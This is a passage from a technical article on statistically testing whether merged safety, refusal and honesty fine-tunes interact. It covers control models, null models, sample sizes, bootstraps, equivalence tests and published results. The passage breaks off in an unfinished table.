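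Random noise is a weak substitute for training, because trained vectors point in directions that affect behavior. A stronger control replaces B with a fine-tune unrelated to safety. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined four cases in which a defense against one risk had raised another, and compared each with a model fine-tuned on grade-school math with a matched update budget. In two cases, the math training lowered the risk that the defense had raised. In the other two, it also raised the risk, by 10.1% where the defense had raised it by 35.7%, and by 19.9% where the defense had raised it by 56.3%. Roughly a third of the increase in those two cases could have come from fine-tuning of any kind.

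Repeating a fine-tune with another random seed shows whether an interaction comes from the two behaviors or from one particular pair of training runs. Extra test prompts can't show this, because they only measure the same models more precisely. A second seed also provides a realistic sham combination of two refusal vectors trained on identical data. Zhu and colleagues found such pairs to be the least additive in their comparison, after expecting them to be nearly additive. An interaction between refusal and honesty is easier to interpret when testers can compare it with the interaction between two separately trained refusal vectors.

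A jointly trained model learns from both datasets in a single fine-tune. If it over-refuses as much as the merge does, the main cause is probably a conflict between the datasets, not the merging. If only the merge over-refuses, adding the weights is the likelier cause. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) used this comparison on a text-classification model and predicted that merging would barely change accuracy on types of input that no fine-tune had covered. One DARE merge at full strength moved a score by 7.7 points, whereas the jointly trained models, a combination of separate models' predictions, and gentler merges all stayed within 2.6 points.

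The results of joint training depend on how developers mix the data, so it doesn't provide a single benchmark. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with three mixing methods. The average gain was 3.9% with hand-set proportions, 7.7% with data selected by a reward model, and 10.2% with data selected by a measure of conflict between datasets. Plain weight averaging of separate fine-tunes gained 7.4%, so it beat only the hand-set proportions. For a test of interaction, the joint model should be trained on exactly the examples that produced the separate vectors, without filtering. The natural comparison is with the merge at a = b = 1. To compare the joint model with an average of the vectors, the tester can halve its task vector.

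### Controls for TIES and DARE

Comparing a TIES merge with untrimmed fine-tunes would count the damage from trimming as an interaction. Applying TIES to each vector alone as a control removes only part of this error, because TIES averages entries that A and B both keep with the same sign. The merge then contains half of A's entry, while the control contains all of it.

Zhu and colleagues found that their TIES merges moved only 40% to 70% as far from the base as plain addition would have. Their additive prediction overshot as a result, and they left the search for a suitable reference to future work. One candidate is to split the finished merge into the parts that came from A and from B:

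| A's entry | B's entry | TIES result | A's part | B's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.25 | +0.15 |

Because the two parts add up exactly to the merged vector, a factorial design that uses them as controls measures only the interaction inside the network. The difference between A's part and TIES applied to A alone shows how much B changed A's contribution before the network processed any prompt. The same distinction matters for Task Singular Vectors, one of five operators compared in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), because it reshapes overlapping directions in the two vectors before adding them.

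For DARE, the single-vector controls should use the same random deletions as the merge. Otherwise, the control and the merge would keep different samples of A's entries, which could produce a difference unrelated to B. Repeating the whole factorial with several sets of deletions shows how much the result depends on chance.

### Three or more fine-tunes

With three fine-tunes, a tester can measure whether C changes the interaction between A and B. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) defines an interaction as a difference between treatment effects and extends the definition to any number of factors. For three, it gives

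three-way interaction = ABC − AB − AC − BC + A + B + C − base

The signs alternate with the number of fine-tunes in each model, a pattern that mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion. Here is a constructed example:

| Base | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 28% | 34% | 22% | 26% | 24% | 17% |

Adding the three separate effects to the base rate predicts a 12% failure rate for the full merge. The actual rate is 17%, which is 5 points of antagonism under response additivity. The pairs are also antagonistic, by 4, 2 and 2 points, and adding those interactions raises the prediction to 20%. The full merge is 3 points safer than that, so the three-way interaction is −3 points.

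Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, call the comparison with single drugs the net interaction and the comparison with all smaller combinations the emergent interaction. They define both under Bliss independence. Let w be the fraction of the base model's failures that remain, such as 30/40 = 0.75 for A. Their emergent interaction is then

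w(ABC) − w(A)w(BC) − w(B)w(AC) − w(C)w(AB) + 2w(A)w(B)w(C)

In the example this equals −0.055, or 2.2 points of synergy in the failure rate. The net Bliss prediction is 17.9%, so the merge shows 0.9 points of net synergy. Under response additivity, it showed 5 points of net antagonism. Anyone reporting a three-way interaction therefore has to name the null model and say whether the interaction is net or emergent.

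Tekin and colleagues tested eight antibiotics at three low doses each, in combinations of up to five. They tested 251 two-drug combinations and 13,608 five-drug combinations. As the number of drugs rose, both net and emergent interactions became more common, with net interactions shifting toward synergy and emergent ones toward antagonism. Only 11% of the five-drug combinations with emergent antagonism also had net antagonism.

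*Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, however, accurately predicted the effects of combinations of up to ten drugs from measurements of pairs, using a model in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others. The two findings are compatible because an emergent interaction under Bliss independence means that one rule for combining pairs failed, and another may still work. Neither result shows how common three-way interactions are among task vectors, so a developer has to measure at least some of them.

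A full factorial of k fine-tunes has 2^k models, or 8 for three fine-tunes and 32 for five. Testing five fine-tunes at four coefficients each, including zero, takes 1,024 models. *Sample-efficient identification of high-dimensional antibiotic synergy with a normalized diagonal sampling design* reduces the number of combinations by extending the ray to every subset of drugs, with each drug in a subset at the same fraction of its own reference dose. For five fine-tunes and three nonzero coefficients, this design takes 94 models.

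Fractional factorial designs leave out some subsets of the fine-tunes. This causes confounding, which means that two different effects produce the same pattern of scores. Suppose a tester studies three fine-tunes with only four models, A, B, C and ABC. A does nothing, while B and C each lower the failure rate from 40% to 20% and together also give 20%. Model A therefore fails 40% of the time, and the other three fail 20% of the time. The two models with A average 30% and the two without it average 20%, so A appears to add 10 points of failures, although the difference is actually caused by the antagonism between B and C.

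Larger fractions confound the effects of interest with effects that researchers hope are negligible. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a planned trial of five components that uses 16 of the 32 combinations and confounds each two-way interaction with a three-way one. The trial's planners accepted this because they expected no sizeable three-way interactions, based on their theory, but merging has no comparable theory.

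Chang and Wong (2026), in *Two-level non-regular fractional factorial designs for public health studies*, recommend non-regular designs, in which effects overlap only partly. They compare a 12-run design with a standard 16-run design for six factors. If a researcher later narrows the study to any four of the six, the smaller design can still separate all of their main effects and two-way interactions. The standard design can do this for only 12 of the 15 possible sets of four. Both designs require three-way interactions to be negligible, but the smaller one has 11 quantities to estimate from 12 scores, which leaves almost no information for checking that assumption.

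For safety merges, a better compromise is to score the base, every fine-tune alone, every pair and the full merge. With five fine-tunes, this takes 17 models instead of the 32 needed to cover every combination. With twelve, it takes 80 instead of 4,096. The tester can then check whether the results from the single fine-tunes and pairs predict the full merge's score. If they don't, the tester can build the three-way merges to find the cause.

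### A protocol for refusal and honesty

Suppose a team has a refusal vector R and an honesty vector H from the same base model and plans to average them. Before scoring any merge, the team writes down its main null model, its coefficients and the size of interaction that would matter. It then builds the models below. The controls use a coefficient of 0.5 for each vector unless the table gives another.

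| Purpose | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient grid | Base + rR + hH, with r and h each at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 25 |
| Norm matching | R and H rescaled to equal length in each layer: each alone, then both | 3 |
| Random vectors | A random vector as long as H, alone and with R; another as long as R, alone and with H; three draws of each | 12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | A math vector: alone, with R and with H | 3 |
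| Second seed | New vectors R₂ and H₂: each alone, both together, R with R₂, and H with H₂ | 5 |
| Joint training | The vector from one model trained on both datasets, at 0.5 and at 1 | 2 |
| TIES, if the team might ship it | The TIES merge, TIES on R alone, TIES on H alone, and the merge's R part and H part | 5 |

This makes 55 models from six training runs. The grid includes the planned average, its half-strength controls, the full-strength parents, the equal-coefficient ray and the line of weighted averages. The team scores every model on the same prompts:

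| Property | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Failure rate on harmful prompts, reported separately for direct requests, role-play and other languages |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless prompts refused, including prompts that only look harmful |
| Honesty | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the rate of invented facts in free-form answers |
| Excessive caution | Share of answerable factual questions that the model declines to answer |
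| General capability | Knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding and instruction-following (IFEval) |
| Basic function | Perplexity on ordinary text |

Yang and colleagues provide a useful starting set of tests: SaladBench for harmful prompts, OR-Bench for over-refusal and HaluEval-Wild for invented facts. Choudhary and colleagues tested refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts but did not test general capability, so their scores can't show whether a merged model also lost unrelated abilities.

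The team keeps each metric separate and saves the result for every prompt, so it can calculate the union of the two controls. It also records the logits for the first token of each answer. People check a sample of the judge's decisions for each main model.

The effect of prompt format needs a separate check. Zhu and colleagues advise testing merges on the kinds of raw prompts users will send, because the fine-tuning template nearly erased an interaction contrast on otherwise identical prompts. The team can run the main factorial with raw prompts, the training template, and a chat template not used in either fine-tune.

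A team with a small budget can start with six models: the base, R and H at full strength, their average, and R and H at half strength. If the average differs from its prediction by more than noise would explain, the second-seed factorial comes next, because the other controls are of little use if the interaction doesn't recur.

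## How much data is needed to tell an interaction from noise?

Every failure rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. An interaction combines four of these estimates, so it has the sampling error of all four, and it is often smaller than the effects of the individual fine-tunes. A test with more than enough prompts to detect each fine-tune's effect may have far too few to detect an interaction.

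### The standard error of an interaction

Suppose each model answers n prompts once, and the prompts are independent draws from one population. If a model's true failure rate is p, its measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the four models answer separate sets of prompts, their errors are independent and the variances add, even for the two rates that response additivity subtracts:

standard error = √(V/n)

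V = base(1 − base) + A(1 − A) + B(1 − B) + AB(1 − AB)

With failure rates near 50%, each term of V is about 0.25. At 400 prompts per model, the interaction estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±10 points (1.96 standard errors). The effect of A alone involves only two rates, so its interval is about ±7 points.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

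n = 7.85 × V / effect²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the equivalent formula for comparing two models. When rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point effect of A takes about 390 prompts per model, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 780. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 3,100, eight times as many as the 10-point effect of A.

Many safety tests are much smaller than this. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared pairs of fine-tuned models on 35 harmful requests. For comparisons with little or no change, the smallest difference the test could detect with 80% power ranged from 11 to 23 points.

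### The running example at 400 prompts

Bliss independence multiplies rates, so its standard error is simplest on the log scale. A small error in p changes log(p) by that error divided by p, which makes the variance of log(p) about (1 − p)/(np). If the model failed on f prompts, this equals 1/f − 1/n. For the whole contrast:

standard error = √(1/f_base + 1/f_A + 1/f_B + 1/f_AB − 4/n)

In the running example, the four models fail on 160, 80, 40 and 28 of 400 prompts. The merge fails on 7% of prompts against a Bliss prediction of 5%, so the log ratio is log(0.07/0.05) = 0.336, with a standard error of 0.26 and a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.85. The merge could have anything from 16% fewer failures than Bliss predicts to more than twice as many, so these data do not establish the apparent antagonism. If the true rates equal the measured ones, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,900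 prompts per model.

The merged model's 28 failures account for nearly half the variance. Adding 400 prompts that no model fails would leave the estimate at 0.336 and not narrow the interval.

In percentage points, the three null models give these results at 400 prompts per model:

| Null model | Merge minus prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Response additivity | +17 points | +9.7 to +24.3 |
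| Bliss independence | +2 points | −1.1 to +5.1 |
| Highest single agent | −3 points | −6.9 to +0.9 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and it measures the distance from an impossible prediction. The third is also biased when the two fine-tunes are about equally good, because the lower of two noisy rates tends to be too low. If both true rates are 10%, the lower measured rate at 400 prompts will be about 0.8 percentage points below that on average, which makes the merge look slightly antagonistic.

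### What shared prompts change

These calculations assume that each model gets separate prompts. In practice, all four models usually answer the same prompts, and the analysis should account for this. For response additivity, the tester scores each model's response as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then calculates AB − A − B + base for each prompt. The standard error of the interaction is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

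When two models do poorly on the same prompts, their errors partly cancel in a comparison, which Miller calls a "free" reduction in variance. The gain is less certain with four models, because correlation between either parent and the merge or the base reduces the variance, but correlation between the two parents, or between the merge and the base, increases it. If the four models had equal variances and every pair had the same correlation r, the variance would fall to 1 − r times its unpaired value.

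The running example can go either way. Suppose A and B fail only on prompts that the base fails, and they share 20 failures, as chance predicts. The merge's 28 failures could then fall in different places:

| Where the merge fails | Standard error, log scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts that both parents fail, 4 that only A fails, 4 that only B fails | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.58 |
| 4 prompts that both parents fail, 24 that both had repaired | 0.26 | −0.18 to 0.85 |

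In the top row, the same four failure rates are enough to establish Bliss antagonism for these models, because the merge mostly fails on the same prompts as its parents. In the bottom row, pairing the results by prompt doesn't help. Nobody can tell from published failure rates which case holds, so testers need to release results for each prompt.

The standard error also needs correcting when prompts are related. If 400 prompts consist of 100 harmful requests, each in four jailbreak templates, and a model treats all four versions of a request alike, the test has only 100 independent prompts and the standard error is twice what it would be with 400. Miller found that standard errors allowing for such groups were three times as large as those ignoring them on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of most questions and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as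 the unit of analysis.

### Prompts, answers and training runs

A measured interaction would change if the tester drew other prompts, sampled other answers to the same prompts, or trained the two fine-tunes again with other random seeds. A rough formula separates these sources:

variance = T²/R + P²/n + D²/(nRK)

Here R is the number of independent pairs of training runs, n is the number of prompts, and K is the number of answers each model gives per prompt. T, P and D are the standard deviations that come from training, prompts and answer sampling. With constructed values of 3, 50 and 55 points, the results are:

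| Pairs of training runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 400 | 5 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 3.1 points |

Five pairs of runs on 400 prompts each are slightly more precise than one pair on 4,000, with half as many answers to score. One pair of runs can't bring the standard error below 3 points, however many prompts the tester adds.

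Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that noise from sampling answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On the 164 coding problems of HumanEval, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance, while a paired comparison that averages over repeated answers needs 2–4 points. For refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt from a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

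Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers less random, because this changes the behavior being measured. It can also turn random variation among answers to the same prompt into differences between prompts, which averaging over answers can't remove.

A new sampling seed changes each answer independently, so the errors average out over many prompts, but Wang notes that a new training seed can shift the answers to many prompts in the same direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data with the same settings. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the training seed and partly on answer sampling.

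Other comparisons found less variation. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed within their margins of error. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal recipes, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. Over-refusal differed by up to 8 points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Detecting an interaction may therefore take more training runs for over-refusal than for refusal.

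Whether to include T in the calculation depends on the claim. A team that will ship one particular merge needs to know only how the two sets of weights in that merge interact, so it can leave T out. A team making a general claim about how refusal training and honesty training interact has to include T.

### A hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. A hierarchical bootstrap does this at more than one level. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a version for language models, the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples training seeds and test examples together. For a merge with R pairs of training runs, it would work as follows:

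1. Draw R pairs of runs at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear twice and others not at all. Each pair brings its two single-vector controls and its merge.
2. Draw n prompts with replacement, or whole groups of related prompts. Use the same draw for every model and every run, and keep all the answers to a drawn prompt together.
3. Calculate the four failure rates from the drawn runs and prompts, then the interaction under the chosen null model.
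4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Averaging over seeds and resampling only the test cases leaves out the variation between training runs. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term recordings, one gain of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged over five seeds. When they also resampled the seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect.

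The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. With two pairs, half the draws contain the same pair twice, and the method captures only about half the true variance between runs. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) used a sensible safeguard, counting a claim only if the bootstrap agreed with a t interval, which is much wider when there are few seeds.

Training fine-tunes A and B five times each allows 25 merges, but the results are not independent, because each run appears in five merges. The bootstrap should therefore resample the A runs and the B runs separately.

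### "No interaction detected" and "additive"

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two fine-tunes combine additively. The interval in the running example includes zero, but it also includes a merge with twice the predicted failures. To claim additivity, a team has to show that any interaction is smaller than some margin that it chose in advance. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests:

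1. Choose the margin, the largest interaction that would not matter in practice.
2. Test whether the interaction could be as low as minus the margin. Reject this if (estimate + margin)/standard error is above 1.645.
3. Test whether it could be as high as plus the margin. Reject this if (estimate − margin)/standard error is below −1.645.
4. Call the merge additive within the margin only if both tests reject.

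This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. When the standard error comes from a few training runs, a larger cutoff from the t distribution replaces 1.645.

Suppose a team accepts a margin of 0.2 on the log scale, meaning between 18% fewer and 22% more failures than Bliss predicts. For the 7% merge, the lower test gives (0.336 + 0.2)/0.264 = 2.0, which is above 1.645, so the team can rule out synergy beyond the margin. The upper test gives 0.5, well above the required −1.645, so the team can't rule out antagonism. Even if Bliss independence held exactly and the merge's true failure rate were 5%, the team would need about 7,200 separate prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing both tests.

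Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply these tests by treating each training run as one observation. They revisited a comparison of two training methods whose accuracy scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original study had tried to show that the methods were equal within 0.01, but with two runs of each, its chance of success was about 3%. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of success would have required about 12 runs of each.

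A team without an agreed margin can follow Kaplan and report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the running example that range is ±0.77, so the team can conclude only that the merge's failure rate is within a factor of about 2.2 of the Bliss prediction. A very large test can detect a real interaction that is too small to matter, as when the 95% interval runs from 1 to 3 points and the margin is 5.

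### Judge errors

Using more prompts does not remove a judge's bias. If the judge makes the same errors on all four models, the response-additivity interaction keeps its sign and shrinks somewhat, but under Bliss independence the same errors can create an apparent interaction where none exists. For example, if the Bliss prediction holds exactly, with true failure rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, but the judge marks 3% of safe answers as failures, the measured rates become 41.8%, 22.4%, 12.7% and 7.9%. The Bliss prediction from the measured rates is 6.8%, so the merge appears to fail 15% more often than predicted.

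A judge's error rate can also differ between models. In SkillSafe-Bench, for example, the judges became more accurate as one merge coefficient increased. People should check answers from each of the four models without knowing which model wrote them. Checking a few answers can reveal a large bias, but the estimate is too imprecise to correct a small one. If the judge is wrong on about 3% of answers, checking 100 answers per model leaves an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points in the corrected interaction, almost as much as the sampling error at 400 prompts.

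Random judge errors matter less than the number of questions. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would have improved precision much more than using a more consistent judge.

### Many pairs, metrics and null models

If none of the 66 pairs among twelve fine-tunes interacted, tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives on each metric. Holm's correction, which *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* also used, limits these false positives. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/66 (about 0.00076), the next below 0.05/65, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For the running example, meeting the 0.05/66 threshold raises the number of prompts needed from about 1,900 to about 4,300.

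Interactions that stand out in a large screen tend to look larger than they are. Kaplan tested seven behaviors and found the clearest changes in two, one of which fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan retested those two with new questions, the fall was 12 points. A team that screens many merges should likewise retest the striking ones on new prompts and, ideally, new training runs.

Choosing the null model after seeing the scores is another form of multiple testing, because a team that can pick either Bliss independence or highest single agent has two chances to find the result it wants. Holm's correction fixes this only if the team counts every null model and scale it tried.

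### Tests from drug research

Demidenko and Miller (2019), in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, turned the Bliss rule into a t-test. Each experiment has several replicates of the control, drug A, drug B and the combination. The test takes logs of the surviving fractions and compares

mean log A + mean log B − mean log control − mean log combination

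with its standard error. In one experiment on breast cancer cells with three dishes per group, Bliss independence predicted 65% more surviving cells than the combination left. The dishes varied so much that the p-value was 0.129, so even this apparently strong synergy was not significant. Demidenko and Miller criticize software that averages the replicates before testing, because it discards this variation.

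Training runs correspond to dishes, but the test has to be changed for merges. It assumes that the four groups are independent, whereas a merge contains the same task vectors as its controls. It also assumes equal variance on the log scale, but in the running example the standard error of the merge's log failure rate is three times the base's. A tester can avoid both problems by calculating the log contrast separately for each pair of training runs and testing whether the average is zero. With five pairs, the average has to exceed 2.78 times its standard error.

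For a whole grid of doses, the BIGL software package provides the meanR and maxR tests. The meanR test measures whether the combinations depart from the null model overall. The maxR test identifies individual combinations that depart from it, and corrects for the fact that the largest of many deviations will be big by chance. Without this correction, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 independent merges with no interaction falls outside its 95% interval.

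*Statistical detection of synergy* extends both tests to data with unequal variances and to Loewe, Bliss and highest-single-agent null models. Allowing unequal variances suits failure rates, whose variance depends on the rate. The null models performed similarly in the paper's simulations, so it recommends choosing one based on knowledge of the problem.

### Does a pairwise model predict new combinations better?

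With many combinations, a team can also test for interactions by checking whether modeling them improves predictions. It fits an additive model to some of the combinations, fits a second model that adds a term for every pair, and compares their errors on the remaining combinations. Unnecessary pair terms mostly fit noise, so they don't reduce the error on new data.

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, did this with ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA. They suppressed different combinations of rows and measured how much the model's loss rose. They used 78 combinations to fit the models, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them. R² is the share of variation that a model predicts, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average:

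| Model | R² at half suppression |
|---|---|
| Sum of the separately measured effects | −0.02 |
| Additive model fitted to combinations | 0.52 |
| Fitted model with all 45 pairs | 0.89 |

The fitted additive model is the right baseline for the pairwise model, because almost anything would have beaten the simple sum, and fitting alone recovered much of the lost accuracy without any pair terms. The pairwise model still cut the fitted additive model's average error by 55%, and it had lower error in all 100 random re-divisions of the data. Its largest pair term matched a direct measurement, in which removing one row raised the loss by 0.02, removing another raised it by 0.01, and removing both raised it by 2.04.

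*ObserverBench* (2026) reports a similar result for eight attention heads, the components that move information between words. With 40 measurements, the average error was 0.202 for the additive model and 0.045 for the pairwise model. With 128 measurements, the errors were 0.121 and 0.040, so more data helped the additive model, but its error was still about three times as large.

Tzanakakis and colleagues took their procedure from *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), which also reports a case where pair terms did not help. Erramilli pushed the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts and measured the model's preference for refusing. The additive model reached an R² of 0.983 on new combinations. Adding 28 pair terms increased the average error by 0.3%, with an interval from a 3.6% increase to a 5.7% decrease. Erramilli had set 5%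 as the smallest improvement that would matter, so the result justified keeping the simpler model but did not prove that the effects were additive.

These studies changed parts of one network rather than merging fine-tunes, but the same check works for merges if there are enough of them. Four scores are too few, because a model with an interaction term fits all four perfectly. Five fine-tunes at fixed coefficients give 32 combinations, and the pairwise model has 16 quantities to estimate, which leaves some merges for testing. For two fine-tunes, a 5×5 coefficient grid is enough if the additive model has a separate value for each coefficient of A and of B. If the additive model were linear in each coefficient instead, the pair term could improve predictions just by fitting curvature in the separate effects of A and B.

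## What do direct measurements of interaction between task vectors show?

Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of merged language models with those expected if the task vectors did not interact. Some pairs of task vectors were clearly non-additive, but the size of the departure from additivity depended heavily on the prompts, and even on the template around them. One of the six tasks was safety training, so the results bear only indirectly on safety merges.

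### A null model for the next token

For each pair of task vectors, Zhu and colleagues gave a prompt to every model on their 7×7 coefficient grid, which contains 36 merges, and recorded the logits for the next token. Their null model is response additivity applied to logits:

predicted logit = logit(A) + logit(B) − logit(base)

They calculated this for every token in the vocabulary, using controls at the merge's own coefficients. Softmax then turns the predicted logits into probabilities. The same prediction can be written as a product:

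predicted probability ∝ P(A) × P(B) / P(base)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so once this calculation is done for every token, the results have to be divided by their total to make them add up to 1.

For instance, suppose the next token on one prompt starts either a harmful answer or a refusal, and the chance of a harmful answer is 40% for the base, 20% for A and 10% for B. Multiplying A's and B's probabilities and dividing by the base's gives 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.05 for a harmful answer, which is the Bliss prediction, and 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.2 for a refusal. Dividing both by their total, 1.25, gives the log-odds prediction, which is 4% for a harmful answer and 96% for a refusal.

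To measure how far a merge departs from the prediction, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, a distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

M is the average of P and Q, and the formula measures how far each lies from M, summed over all tokens. The JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. If the merge in the example assigns a 7% probability to a harmful answer, its JSD from the 4% prediction is 0.0022.

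A pair of fine-tunes that barely changes the model will have a small JSD from almost any prediction. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided by the merge's distance from the base:

interaction ratio = mean JSD(merge, prediction) / mean JSD(merge, base)

In the example, the merge's JSD from the base is 0.082, so the ratio is 2.7%. Both means cover all prompts and all 36 merges. Averaging before dividing keeps one prompt with a tiny denominator from dominating the result.

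The ratio can detect non-additivity but can't distinguish synergy from antagonism, because a JSD is never negative. A merge with a 1.8% chance of a harmful answer would be safer than the predicted 4%, but its JSD from the prediction would be 0.0022, the same as that of the 7% merge, which is less safe than predicted.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had earlier used a measure called the disentanglement error to map interference across values of two coefficients. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) defines this error for image classifiers as the share of task A's inputs on which the merged model and the A-only model give different answers, plus the corresponding share for task B. The error measures departures from weight disentanglement, not from additivity, so the effects of two refusal vectors could add perfectly and the error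 could still be large.

### Models, tasks and predictions

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B as base models. They trained LoRA fine-tunes for math, code, general instruction following and safety, each on 3,000 examples and with three random seeds. The safety examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers labeled for safety. On the smallest Qwen model, they repeated the main comparison with full fine-tuning to check whether the results came from LoRA. They matched the norms of the vectors in each experiment and tested each merge on several types of prompt, with 60 prompts per type.

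The main contrast is the interaction ratio for code+safety minus the ratio for code+math, in percentage points. Within each seed, both pairs contain the same code vector, so they differ only in the second.

The first results on the 1.5-billion-weight model were exploratory. Zhu and colleagues wrote down predictions before running the other experiments, but kept them in their own dated files rather than in a public registry. They report in the paper that several of these predictions were wrong.

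### The result depends on the prompts

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Code | +6.2 | +6.0 | +9.5 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| Instruction | +5.3 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Safety | +5.5 | +2.0 | +3.9 | not tested | not tested |

On code prompts, code+safety was less additive than code+math in every setting and with all three seeds. For the 1.5B model, the 95% interval for this difference was 4.1 to 7.9 points. On math prompts, the same merges showed no difference, with an interval of −0.8 to 0.9. The difference on code and instruction prompts was largest in the 7B model, which is evidence that vectors don't interact only because small models lack capacity.

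The absence of a contrast on math prompts applies only to the ratio. The 1.5B model's numerators and denominators give a different picture:

| Prompts | Pair | JSD from prediction | JSD from base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | code+math | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Math | code+safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |
| Code | code+math | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | code+safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
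| Safety | code+math | 0.0020 | 0.047 | 4.2% |
| Safety | code+safety | 0.0192 | 0.310 | 6.2% |

On math prompts, code+safety was 2.4 times as far from its additive prediction as code+math was. It had also moved 2.3 times as far from the base, so the two deviations were almost equal in proportion to how far each combination had moved.

The same division matters more on safety prompts, where code+safety had the largest absolute departure from additivity in the table, almost ten times that of code+math. But the merge had also moved 6.6 times as far from the base, so dividing by that distance reduced the contrast to 2 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The ratio tends to look small where a safety vector has its greatest effect, which is also where safety testers most need to know about interactions. Studies that use this ratio on safety merges should also report its numerator,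 the absolute departure.

### Predictions for pairs not yet trained

Zhu and colleagues next added two tasks, summarization and English-to-French translation. Before training on them, they predicted that each would interact more with safety or instruction following than with math. All eight comparisons matched the predictions when they averaged the ratio over six types of prompt. The average ratio ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the four pairs that included safety or instruction following, and was 6.1% and 8.5% for the two that included math.

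The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the comparisons come from only six pairs, which share fine-tunes. To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues considered all 12 ways of swapping the labels of the four original tasks. Only the real labels gave eight correct predictions, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, which is the lowest this design could produce.

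The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the type of prompt. They were right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but in only four of eight on code prompts and three of eight on math prompts. A developer therefore couldn't use a ranking of pairs from one type of prompt to choose which merges to test on another.

The results show no consistent difference between safety training and instruction following in how much they interact with other tasks. Safety interacted more with translation (16.6% against 10.4%) but less with summarization (9.4% against 11.0%).

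### The same prompts in different templates

In the next experiment, Zhu and colleagues held 60 code prompts from public benchmarks constant and changed only the text around them. One version used the Alpaca template, a fixed layout with an instruction and a space for the response, which all the fine-tunes had been trained with. Another used ChatML, Qwen's own chat format, which none of them had been trained with.

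| Format of the code prompts | Contrast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
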